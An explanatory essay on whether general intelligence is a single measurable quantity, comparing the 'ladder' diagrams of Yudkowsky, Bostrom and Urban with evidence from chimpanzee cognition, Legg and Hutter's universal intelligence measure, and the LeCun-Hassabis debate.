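# Is general intelligence a real category? The ladder from apes to civilisation, and how AI compares with chimpanzees

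## The ladder and what it claims

The ladder of intelligence is a picture that ranks animals, people and machines on a single line from least to most intelligent. A mouse is usually near the bottom, with a chimpanzee above it, then ordinary people, then Albert Einstein, and a future computer somewhere above them all. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn versions of it since the 2000s, mostly to argue that machines could pass from animal-level to superhuman ability with little warning. The ranking makes sense only if "intelligence" names one quantity that a mouse, a physicist and a computer program all have in different amounts. Psychologists, biologists and philosophers have long disputed whether such a quantity exists, and this is what people are arguing about when they ask whether general intelligence is a real category.

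Much of the ladder's argument depends on the step from chimpanzee to human. Humans have cities, vaccines and particle accelerators and chimpanzees don't, which the ladder explains by a difference in intelligence. Chimpanzees are also among the closest living relatives of humans, and psychologists have spent a century testing their memory, planning and tool use. Experiments, and not only drawings of the ladder, can therefore inform a comparison between chimpanzees and AI.

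### The diagrams

The best-known version comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay contains three horizontal lines. One runs from "village idiot" to Einstein, which Yudkowsky presents as the scale of everyday life, where people deal only with other people. Another places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end, then continues right, past any human, to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. A third spaces mouse, chimp, village idiot, average human, college professor, transhuman and Einstein evenly. Yudkowsky attributes this line to some academics who write about transhumanism (the project of taking people past their biological limits), based on a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman. Putting Einstein above the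 transhuman is presumably a joke at the academics' expense.

Yudkowsky puts Einstein and the village idiot close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by what he calls "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs from either by far more. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a 2006 conference and objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

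Later versions of the ladder added time as a second axis and showed AI climbing it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a machine that starts far below a "human baseline", reaches it, later matches the combined intellect of all humanity, and keeps improving. As Brundage (2015) points out in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, the book follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that Einstein is probably closer to the village idiot than to a superintelligence. In a TED talk excerpted by CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, Bostrom told the same story as a train journey. AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot, and "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", the physicist.

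Tim Urban's blog Wait But Why brought the idea to a large audience in 2015, using a staircase instead of the line. Urban wrote that a machine two steps above humans would exceed them by as much as they exceed chimpanzees. He added that a self-improving machine might take years to climb from the chimpanzee's step to the next one, but only hours per step once it was two steps above humans. At ten steps above, it might climb four steps every second.

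Adding a time axis turns the ladder into a forecast, which depends heavily on where the rungs are placed. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, illustrated this in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. Someone who assumes even spacing might expect AI to reach mouse level in 2020, chimpanzee level in 2030, average human level in 2040 and Einstein's level in 2050. If Yudkowsky's spacing is right, AI could reach the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January. Alexander's earlier *Superintelligence FAQ* described a slower case in which computers gain two points a year on an invented scale, matching rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035, the village idiot in 2050, average people in 2070 and Einstein in 2120. Those dates put 30 points between rat and chimpanzee and 100 between the average person and Einstein. Nobody measured that 100-point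 gap, but it is the only reason the forecast includes fifty years in which people and machines work as equals.

### Order, spacing and cause

The picture bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

**Order** is the claim that every mind can be placed, at least roughly, on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model and separate it from any view about how fast intelligence will grow. Someone who predicts an exponential "intelligence explosion" still needs the linear model, because exponential growth has to be growth in some measurable quantity. They object that there is no principled way to reduce a mind's many strengths and weaknesses to one number. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues more bluntly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on the blog The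 Technium, that if intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank an octopus, a parrot, a horse and a gorilla from dimmest to brightest, and that science has no such ranking. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do.

**Spacing** is the claim that the gaps between rungs have known sizes, which is a stronger claim than order. A ranking can be correct without measuring distances. Mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which, and on their ten-point scale corundum scores 9 and diamond 10, yet diamond is several times harder. For minds, even choosing a unit is hard. Alexander tries the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict, and gets about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. Which step is larger depends on how you compare them. The step from mouse to chimpanzee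 is larger by ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 units against 2).

Yudkowsky's unit, difference in brain design, has a further problem as a guide to AI, because forecasters want to know how much work lies between two levels. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace 2015) uses an analogy to argue that a small difference in design doesn't show that little work is needed. Suppose a yard holds many rocket cars of nearly identical build, some very fast and some barely moving. The slow ones may just have broken fuel tanks, and a mechanic could fix one in an afternoon. That doesn't mean an inventor whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour will soon have a fast one. In the same way, if harmful mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, then weaker and stronger human minds are worse and better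 copies of one design, and their similarity doesn't show how long AI developers would need to get from one to the other. Grace's argument shows that similar brains are poor evidence for a narrow human range, but not that the range is wide. Yudkowsky has since admitted to underestimating the distance, at least in part.

**Cause** is the claim that the intelligence of individual humans explains the rise of civilisation. The publisher's blurb for *Superintelligence*, which Audible reprints, says humans owe their "dominant position" to capabilities that other animals' brains lack. A chimpanzee cannot build a skyscraper and, according to Urban, cannot even grasp that somebody did. Urban argues that speeding up its brain a thousandfold would not help, because it lacks a kind of thinking. One objection is that no single human can build a skyscraper either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher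 at Google, argues in Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* that the great human achievements are collective, and that a random city-dweller probably cannot explain how a flush toilet works. The neuroscientist Chris Summerfield went further in a remark to *Nautilus*, repeated in the Pagosa Daily Post's *How Smart Am I, Really?*, saying he would expect a chimpanzee stranded on a desert island to outlast a person. On this view, civilisation arose from cumulative culture, in which each generation copies and improves the knowledge and techniques of the last.

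These claims are partly independent. The claim about spacing makes no sense without the claim about order, but the order could be right while every published drawing has the spacing wrong, which is roughly the possibility that worries Alexander. The claim about cause requires neither, because a particular human ability, such as language, might explain civilisation even if minds in general can't be ranked on a single scale. The forecasts depend on the claim about cause more than they first appear to. If individual brainpower made humans powerful, a machine with more of it should become powerful too, but if accumulated culture did, it matters how much of that culture a machine can take up and add to.

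### The scale of nature

*Early Comparative Psychology*, a chapter of an online textbook, dates the practice of ranking living things to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or scale of nature, nearly 2,400 years ago. Comparative psychologists, who study the similarities and differences between species' minds, inherited it as the "phylogenetic scale", a continuum from the least intelligent animals to the most intelligent. Most of them took it for granted from Darwin's day until about the 1930s, and traces of it lasted well beyond that.

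In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell published a famous attack on the ladder. They argued that a sequence such as rat, cat, monkey, human is not a line of descent, because living species are the tips of branches on a tree. Dewey, who wrote a textbook account of the argument, explains that no cat ever descended from a rat, and no human from a chimpanzee. Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that was neither, and both lines have been evolving for equally long since they split. A chimpanzee is therefore not an earlier stage of a human, and evolution gives no reason to expect that a slightly cleverer cat would think like a monkey.

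The objection removes a reason for believing in the line but does not prove that no line exists. One can rank animals by weight without supposing that elephants descend from mice, and someone might yet find a measure of intelligence that works the same way. Some comparative psychologists continued to argue for such a ranking. Greenberg, replying to Campbell and Hodos, defended a modified scale of nature built on "integrative levels", with complexity as an indicator of evolutionary progress. The 1969 paper did shift the burden of proof to those who rank species, who now have to say what their ranking measures.

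Popular writing about AI still uses the ladder. Knowledge at Wharton, reporting a talk by Urban, describes computers ending up above people on the "evolutionary ladder", as people are above chimpanzees.

### What "general intelligence" means

People who argue about general intelligence often mean different things by it. Three senses matter here.

Psychologists who study differences between people usually use "general intelligence" to mean a statistical factor. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, number series or mental rotation, tend to do well on the others, and the g factor summarises that tendency in a single score. An IQ result estimates where a person stands on it. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) reports that some researchers treat the factor as a real capacity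 of the mind and others as a useful statistical artefact. Either way, it comes from patterns in human test scores. Chilson and Schwitzgebel therefore don't conclude much from language models scoring above the human average on IQ tests, because the link between those tests and wider ability has been established only in humans.

General intelligence can also mean the breadth of goals a system can achieve. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula multiplies the agent's score in each environment by a weight for that environment and adds up the results. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had very little general intelligence in this sense because it could only play chess. A rat that finds food, avoids cats and learns its way around a sewer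 has more. Breadth comes in degrees, but whether those degrees form one scale depends on the weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any choice of weights is arbitrary.

In the AI industry, "artificial general intelligence" mostly means human-level ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Google DeepMind's description of it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A program that matched human accountants, translators and physics teachers at their work would be a fair candidate. Chimpanzees fall far short of this standard, though they have a good deal of general intelligence in the sense of breadth. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask, half seriously, why apes aren't the standard for artificial general intelligence.

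### Language models, agents and chimpanzees

A language model is an AI system that predicts text. To train one, developers have a large neural network guess each next word or word fragment in an enormous quantity of writing, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to gradually improve its guesses. Further training rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can check, such as working code or a correct sum. The resulting model will attempt almost any task that a user can describe. It can often pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in the text it receives, with no change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The Antikythera chapter counts this as the moment when AI became general, because there is no end to the tasks one can describe.

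An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a file editor or a command line. The model writes a request to use one of them, the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's text, and the model then writes its next request. This continues until the model signals that the job is finished or the software stops it. An agent can therefore act over many steps, detect that something failed and try another way. Its abilities depend on the whole setup, so the same model can do much better or worse with different tools or a different place to keep notes.

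Chimpanzees are great apes native to the forests and savannas of equatorial Africa. Their line is commonly estimated to have separated from the human line roughly six to seven million years ago, and they and bonobos are equally closely related to humans. Field researchers have followed wild communities for decades, notably at Gombe in Tanzania, where Jane Goodall began work in 1960. They can observe how chimpanzees handle problems that arise in the wild, such as fishing for termites with stems, but can control very little. Researchers in zoos, sanctuaries and laboratories can set a precise task and vary it, but their animals may have grown up among humans, taken part in dozens of earlier studies, and lost interest in the food rewards partway through the day. Many experiments have fewer than twenty subjects, and some famous results rest on one or two. A single animal's success shows that a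 chimpanzee can do something, but not how many could. If six animals fail, the task may have been beyond them, or they may not have understood what the experimenter wanted.

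## The case for a single scale

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives Yudkowsky's reason for drawing Einstein beside the village idiot, which comes from population genetics. Complicated biological machinery needs many genes working together. Suppose gene B only helps an animal that also carries gene A. While A is rare, B helps almost none of its carriers, so natural selection does little to spread it. A has to become nearly universal before B can spread, and B before a gene C that depends on both. If only 10 per cent of the population carried each of six interdependent genes, one individual in a million would have the full set. Yudkowsky concludes that all members of a sexually reproducing species share the same complex machinery, apart from mutations that break it and some differences between the sexes. Two birds of the same species may differ in how smooth their feathers are,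 for example, but both will have wings.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had made a similar argument in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990), where they tried to reconcile a universal human nature with each person's genetic uniqueness.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post identified gaps in the argument. Selection can maintain several variants of a gene indefinitely if each does better while it is rare, as happens with some genes for disease resistance. Gene B can also spread when only a fifth of the population carries A, provided B does no harm in those without A. Selection for B is then five times weaker, but may still be strong enough. So people could differ in more than minor details, though the differences would still be far smaller than a whole cognitive organ that some people have and others lack.

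If the argument is roughly right, it makes sense to think of people as better and worse copies of one machine. But the argument doesn't tell us how to put a chimpanzee or a mouse on the same scale as people, because that requires some quantity that all of them have.

### Alexander's yardsticks

Alexander's Slate Star Codex essay lists several things a scale of intelligence could measure: the evolutionary work needed to produce a difference, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and performance on tasks. Alexander had believed that on any of these measures the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee was immense and the gap between an average person and Einstein was trivial. Task performance turned out not to fit this view. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. If the differences between people were trivial,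 a steadily improving program should have covered that range quickly.

One explanation Alexander considers is that chess uses very little of the brain's power. A child whose gaming computer is locked so that it only runs Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a couple of operations per second however fast the computer was. Bad chess players might be doing something like this, while good ones have found a way to use more of the hardware. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving is mostly recognising objects and steering around them, which brains evolved to do, and in 2017 self-driving cars also seemed to be stuck between the worst human drivers and the best. Another possibility is that machines are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and only average out to a human level. Alexander accepts that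 this happens but finds it surprising that the average should fall inside the human range so often.

Alexander thinks the best explanation is that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI project that reached chimpanzee level in five years and continued at the same pace would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level.

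These scores are invented, and Alexander offers weak evidence for them. In one sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, compared with 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. Alexander takes this to mean that the spread among people is about as large as the gap between people and chimpanzees. The spread is 450 cubic centimetres and the gap is at least 550, so the two are close, but brain volume is a poor proxy for intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) puts its correlation with the g factor in humans at about 0.3, with many possible confounders.

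Alexander prefers an explanation that preserves the order of the ladder but not Yudkowsky's spacing between the rungs. It still requires a quantity on which humans rank so far above other animals.

### Information capacity

In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, the psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) propose a single scale, information capacity, which they define as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its subsystems, such as memory, attention and learning. They think human evolution increased this capacity throughout the mind, mainly by packing more neurons into the cortex, and that everything distinctive about human thought followed from the increase.

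Cantlon and Piantadosi argue against what they call "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human success to one special faculty, such as grammar or the ability to reason about other people's beliefs. They object that a special faculty for grammar wouldn't explain mathematics or toolmaking, or why humans do better than other primates at mundane tasks such as remembering which objects they have seen.

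If they are right, other species should partly succeed at the tasks that supposedly only humans can do, and fail as the load increases. In one study of imitation, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one-stage and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching, but only children aged three to four learned the three-stage solution. Another study followed a child and a bonobo who had both learned from the age of three months to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced. He could tell a request to put water in the coke from one to put coke in the water, which requires attention to word order. He had trouble with longer requests, such as one to give Kelly both the peas and the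 sweet potatoes.

The theory also implies that species should differ on simple tests of learning with arbitrary objects, where no special faculty could help. In one test, the animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees reached 90 per cent accuracy after 2,208 trials and monkeys after 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed 203 trials on average, and six-year-olds 96. Memory differs just as much. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000.

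Crows and their relatives are perhaps the most interesting case, because their last common ancestor with primates lived hundreds of millions of years ago. Their brains pack in neurons about as densely as monkeys' do, and they perform about as well as monkeys on many of the same tasks. A theory based on one general quantity can easily explain this similarity, which a theory based on a faculty that evolved only in the human line does not explain.

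The last argument for a single scale is that a small increase in capacity can produce a new kind of ability. For example, it holds that a slightly larger memory can let an animal generalise where before it could only memorise. A learner who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB sees ABA and cannot notice that AB repeats. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this idea with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that generates a given sequence. For sequences of up to four or five items, there was generally no program shorter than the sequence itself, so a learner could do no better than memorise it. For longer sequences, programs shorter than the sequence began to appear, so a learner could pick up a rule and extend it.

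This theory is about as close as biology comes to supporting a ladder. It predicts that species should rank similarly on unrelated tasks, and that no animal with a small capacity should master long, nested rules. It also suggests that machines should gain new abilities as they get larger, without a purpose-built module for each. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that in speech recognition, chess and computer vision, general methods with more computing power overtook systems built on experts' specialised knowledge.

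Yudkowsky also believes in a scale but disagrees about what it measures. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he notes that human brains have about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains but thinks most of the difference is in the algorithms. He argues that if quadrupling the brain of an australopithecine (an early relative of humans) were enough to make a human, humans would have evolved much sooner. But *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, a more recent page on the website for his and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves open whether AI needs only a bit more scaling or some component that current designs lack. The disagreement matters for forecasts because developers can buy more computing power but have to discover better algorithms.

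The evidence has some problems. Boredom or misunderstanding the task can raise the number of trials an animal needs, whatever its capacity. Six-year-olds have had years of people pointing out to them which thing is different. The ranking of species also changes between tasks. Lemurs learn quickly when each new pair of objects is a fresh problem, but slowly when the experimenter reverses which object has the food, whereas apes are quick at both. Nobody has a direct measure of information capacity, so for now researchers mostly infer it from the performance it is supposed to explain. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure and that the answer may vary with the kind of information.

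Cantlon and Piantadosi don't endorse the ladder either. They think specialised abilities rule out a single definition of intelligence for all species, and they make no claim about differences among people. Their evidence supports a rough ordering of primates by learning and memory, but it doesn't show how far the village idiot is from Einstein, and it applies to machines only by analogy.

### A score for any agent

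A scale that includes machines can't depend on neurons. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that would apply to anything that acts, whatever is inside it. They collected definitions by psychologists, took the breadth of goals an agent can achieve as the common core, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

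- π is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, which takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. The reward is a number, and the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
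- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A trillion random digits don't.
- Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

In one of Legg and Hutter's example environments, someone tosses two coins and the agent earns a dollar if it correctly guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. They think almost any game, puzzle or job can be written in this form.

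The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with each additional bit of complexity, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A polynomial that also fits the four numbers gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that, on average, also prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits.

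The formula ranks simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random scores poorly. One that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation scores higher, and it also outscores Deep Blue, which only plays chess. An agent that looks two steps ahead does better still. In a playground example, it gives up a small reward for resting at the bottom of a slide, climbs without reward, and gets a larger reward on the way down. The highest score goes to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with its experience, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K.

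Legg and Hutter could not say where a human would rank on their measure. Because much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, they wondered whether people would score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. Legg and Veness (2011) later worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

### The choice of reference machine

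A task that takes one line in one programming language can take a page in another, so K(μ) has a definite value only after someone chooses a reference machine, the idealised computer on which the programs run. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate between any two machines. Mathematicians usually ignore this constant, but K is in the exponent of Legg and Hutter's formula, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to about a million.

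Suppose there are only two environments. Agent A expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and agent B expects the reverse. On one reference machine, the first environment takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 8, so A scores about 0.028 and B about 0.007. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too, even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Hutter's later paper with Leike, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), showed that the effect can be extreme. Leike and Hutter took a version of AIXI built for one reference machine and defined an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action.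 They then chose a second reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. Under the second machine, that version of AIXI scores close to 0, and every agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. They also proved that for any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score very close to the maximum.

Over all computable environments, the order of agents comes entirely from the weights given to the environments. Without weights, we could say that one agent outranks another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that no agent outranks another by this standard, even in cases that seem clear, because for any policy there are environments that reward exactly what it does and penalise any departure from it.

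This is a serious problem for what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model. Υ does rank every agent once someone fixes a reference machine, and the machines in Leike and Hutter's proofs are contrived, so perhaps a natural machine would give a natural ranking. But it's hard to say what "natural" means. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short translators. That doesn't settle which machine is the standard, and it may not exclude the contrived ones. For a machine that favours one arbitrary policy, the translator in one direction needs only about 10 bits when the tolerance in the proof is one in a thousand. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the complexity of the favoured policy, which is low if the policy is to do nothing.

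Some results don't depend on the reference machine. An agent called BayesExp, which adds extra exploration, eventually performs as well on average as the best possible policy in every computable environment. But this standard is of little use as a measure of intelligence, because reaching it may take a very long time, the agent has to try actions it expects to be disastrous, and it can meet the standard by falling into a trap where no policy does well.

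The idea of scoring agents across many environments also remains defensible. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses that part of Legg and Hutter's approach but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without simplicity to determine how much weight each environment gets, someone has to choose the weights, presumably according to which environments matter to us. The scale would then measure usefulness for some purpose, which is less than Legg and Hutter wanted but may be enough for a forecaster.

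### A rough scale for forecasting

Many people who draw the ladder don't need a universal measure. *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, another page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, grants that it may be hard to say which of two siblings is ahead if each is better at one thing, but says that calling them level starts to look silly if one is better at one thing and the other at two thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need an exact "intelligence level" for ChatGPT, a human and a fruit fly, only the observation that AI is getting better at more and more skills.

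The newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* makes the point with a parody called "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines", which argues that no machine could ever be larger than a human, because "largeness" might mean height, weight or volume, and people vary in all of them. The premises are true, but the conclusion is false, since a cargo ship is larger than a person.

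This reasoning avoids Leike and Hutter's result. No agent outranks another across all computable environments, because in some of them competence lowers an agent's score. But one agent could easily be better than another at every task on a list of a few thousand that people care about, and then it ranks higher under every choice of weights. If it is better at nearly all of them, only very heavy weights on the exceptions will reverse the order. The weights matter most when the two agents have very different strengths.

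*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people and AI can't be placed on a single line. Its author had asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, although the model could program and write in dozens of languages. The author couldn't imagine a person with that mix of abilities. A commenter agreed that the line was not much use for describing the models of the day, but expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years. If so, the period of mixed abilities is short, and a graph covering several decades can ignore it. Another commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after the post, got the 269-word task right.

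The author replied that a single dimension would describe the trend poorly even if AI did surpass people broadly and soon. Both sides have a point, because they want the graph for different things. The graph can reasonably show that machines were once behind people at nearly everything and may soon be ahead. During the years in between, an employer or a regulator can't work out from a single point on the line which jobs a model can do.

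The practical defence also covers only part of the ladder. It supports comparing people with a future AI that beats them at nearly everything, but it doesn't show that AI had to pass through a chimpanzee's level on the way. Another reader of the LessWrong post remarked that a chimpanzee would probably beat even an athletic man at choosing a route through the treetops and judging which branches to avoid. If we compare a chimpanzee with a language model that writes working code but has never had to climb anything, neither beats the other at nearly everything, so "chimpanzee level" has no clear place on a line defined this way.

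## The case that intelligence is many abilities

If neither of two minds is better at nearly everything, anyone who wants to rank them has to decide how much each ability counts. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel think there is no right way to decide. Like Legg and Hutter, they understand general intelligence as achieving many goals in many environments, but they think no fact about the world determines how to count those goals and environments or weigh them against each other.

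Suppose we test a chimpanzee and a language model on three tasks. The scores below are invented and out of 100.

| Task | Chimpanzee | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning a route through trees | 90 | 20 |
| Written arithmetic | 0 | 100 |
| Recalling a new fact a week later | 80 | 30 |
| Average with equal weights | 56.7 | 50 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 | 34 | 70 |

The chimpanzee is ahead if the three tasks count equally, and the model is far ahead if arithmetic counts for 0.6 of the total. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the model overtakes the chimpanzee once arithmetic's weight passes 0.375. That is only slightly more than the third it gets under equal weighting, and it's hard to imagine what evidence could favour one of those weights over the other.

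Equal weights don't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one task. If the tester splits arithmetic into addition and multiplication, and the chimpanzee scores 0 on both while the model scores 100 on both, the chimpanzee's equal-weight average becomes 42.5 and the model's becomes 62.5. The model is now ahead, though neither one's abilities have changed. If the tester also wants total failure at something important to drag down the overall score, they could multiply the scores instead of adding them, and the chimpanzee would then get zero. Anyone who publishes a numerical score for artificial general intelligence has to make choices like these. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a "Model X" that rates a system's intelligence at 3.56, and expect there will always be an equally plausible Model Y that gives a very different answer.

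The example shows that weights can change the order, but not that they usually do. If minds that were good at one thing were generally good at the rest, most weightings would put them in the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think the correlations between abilities are weak, and cite the psychologist Howard Gardner, who argued that people are predisposed to several specific kinds of intellectual work and have no all-purpose faculty. They also ask whether vision belongs in the total. Picking out objects in a cluttered room may have little to do with solving verbal puzzles, but it takes very complex processing, and leaving vision out would exclude a large part of most people's thinking.

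### People as the standard

We could decide how much each ability counts by looking at what humans are good at, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that "human level" is a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard.

The standard for intelligence shifts because people revise it when machines meet it. People considered chess a pinnacle of human intellect until programs mastered it, and then they considered it a narrow skill. I think some of this revision is reasonable, since people once assumed that anything able to play chess well could do many other things, and Deep Blue showed that this assumption was wrong.

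The standard of human-level intelligence is vague because nobody has said which mixtures of strengths and weaknesses would equal a human's. A system that translates eighty languages but can't count the letters in a word might be above or below human level, depending on how much weight each ability gets.

Human level may be an unprincipled standard for AI because it favours what one species happens to find easy. People learn to speak without much trouble but are poor at abstract logic. They also read slowly, forget quickly and can keep only a few things in mind at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes aren't the standard, since they presumably have general intelligence too, "despite being bad at spelling". One practical reason is that people want AI to do human work, which rarely calls for an ape's strengths. But human level then measures usefulness to humans rather than how much intelligence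 something has.

Humans also succeed only in a narrow range of places. Almost all of our plans would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that faulting a language model for failing on a server with no power supply is like a dolphin faulting people for being bad at echolocation.

### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, started a public argument by saying on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun thinks the phrase really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. People are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to search the possible moves. In remarks quoted by Fast Company (2025), LeCun said we seem general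 to ourselves because the problems we can think of are the ones we can grasp.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. He considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation. He also finds it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

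LeCun's argument is about efficiency. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines. They argue that even if brains are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

A simple calculation shows how tiny a share of possible problems humans can solve. A row of ten lights, each on or off, has 1,024 possible patterns. The number of different rules for sorting those patterns into "yes" and "no" is 2^1,024, which has 309 digits. Nearly all of these rules have no regularity, so the only way to learn one is to memorise all 1,024 answers. With a hundred lights, no brain or computer could store the answers. But this supports LeCun's argument less than it seems to, because most of the problems humans can't solve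 are also beyond every machine, and they have no regularity for intelligence to find. Chess is better evidence, because it has plenty of structure and computers exploit it in ways that people can't. Goldfeder and colleagues say that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best player ever, is good at chess only by comparison with other humans.

Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Both sides accept that finite minds specialise, that computers play chess better than people, and that people adapt impressively within their range. LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which is what many others mean by artificial general intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that a month after the argument, at Davos in January, both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence.

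Hassabis disagrees with Goldfeder and colleagues about whether it matters what a system could learn with unlimited resources. In Hassabis's sense, a system is either general or not, and an old laptop running the right learning program would qualify if it had unlimited memory and time. His definition therefore can't be used to rank general systems by intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks, which allows a ranking, though the order could change from one set of tasks to another.

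On the practical side, Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spends a fixed computing budget on a few tasks will beat one that spreads it over many. They want developers to give up on generality and aim for systems that can quickly learn to exceed humans at anything important. The record is mixed so far. As Cantlon and Piantadosi noted, general methods overtook hand-built expertise in chess and computer vision, but a chess program made with general methods may still only play chess. Language models that translate, write code and do mathematics with the same weights are harder to reconcile with LeCun's view.

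Hassabis's example of the 747 and Urban's example of the skyscraper are both weak evidence of general intelligence in individuals, because nobody could build either one alone.

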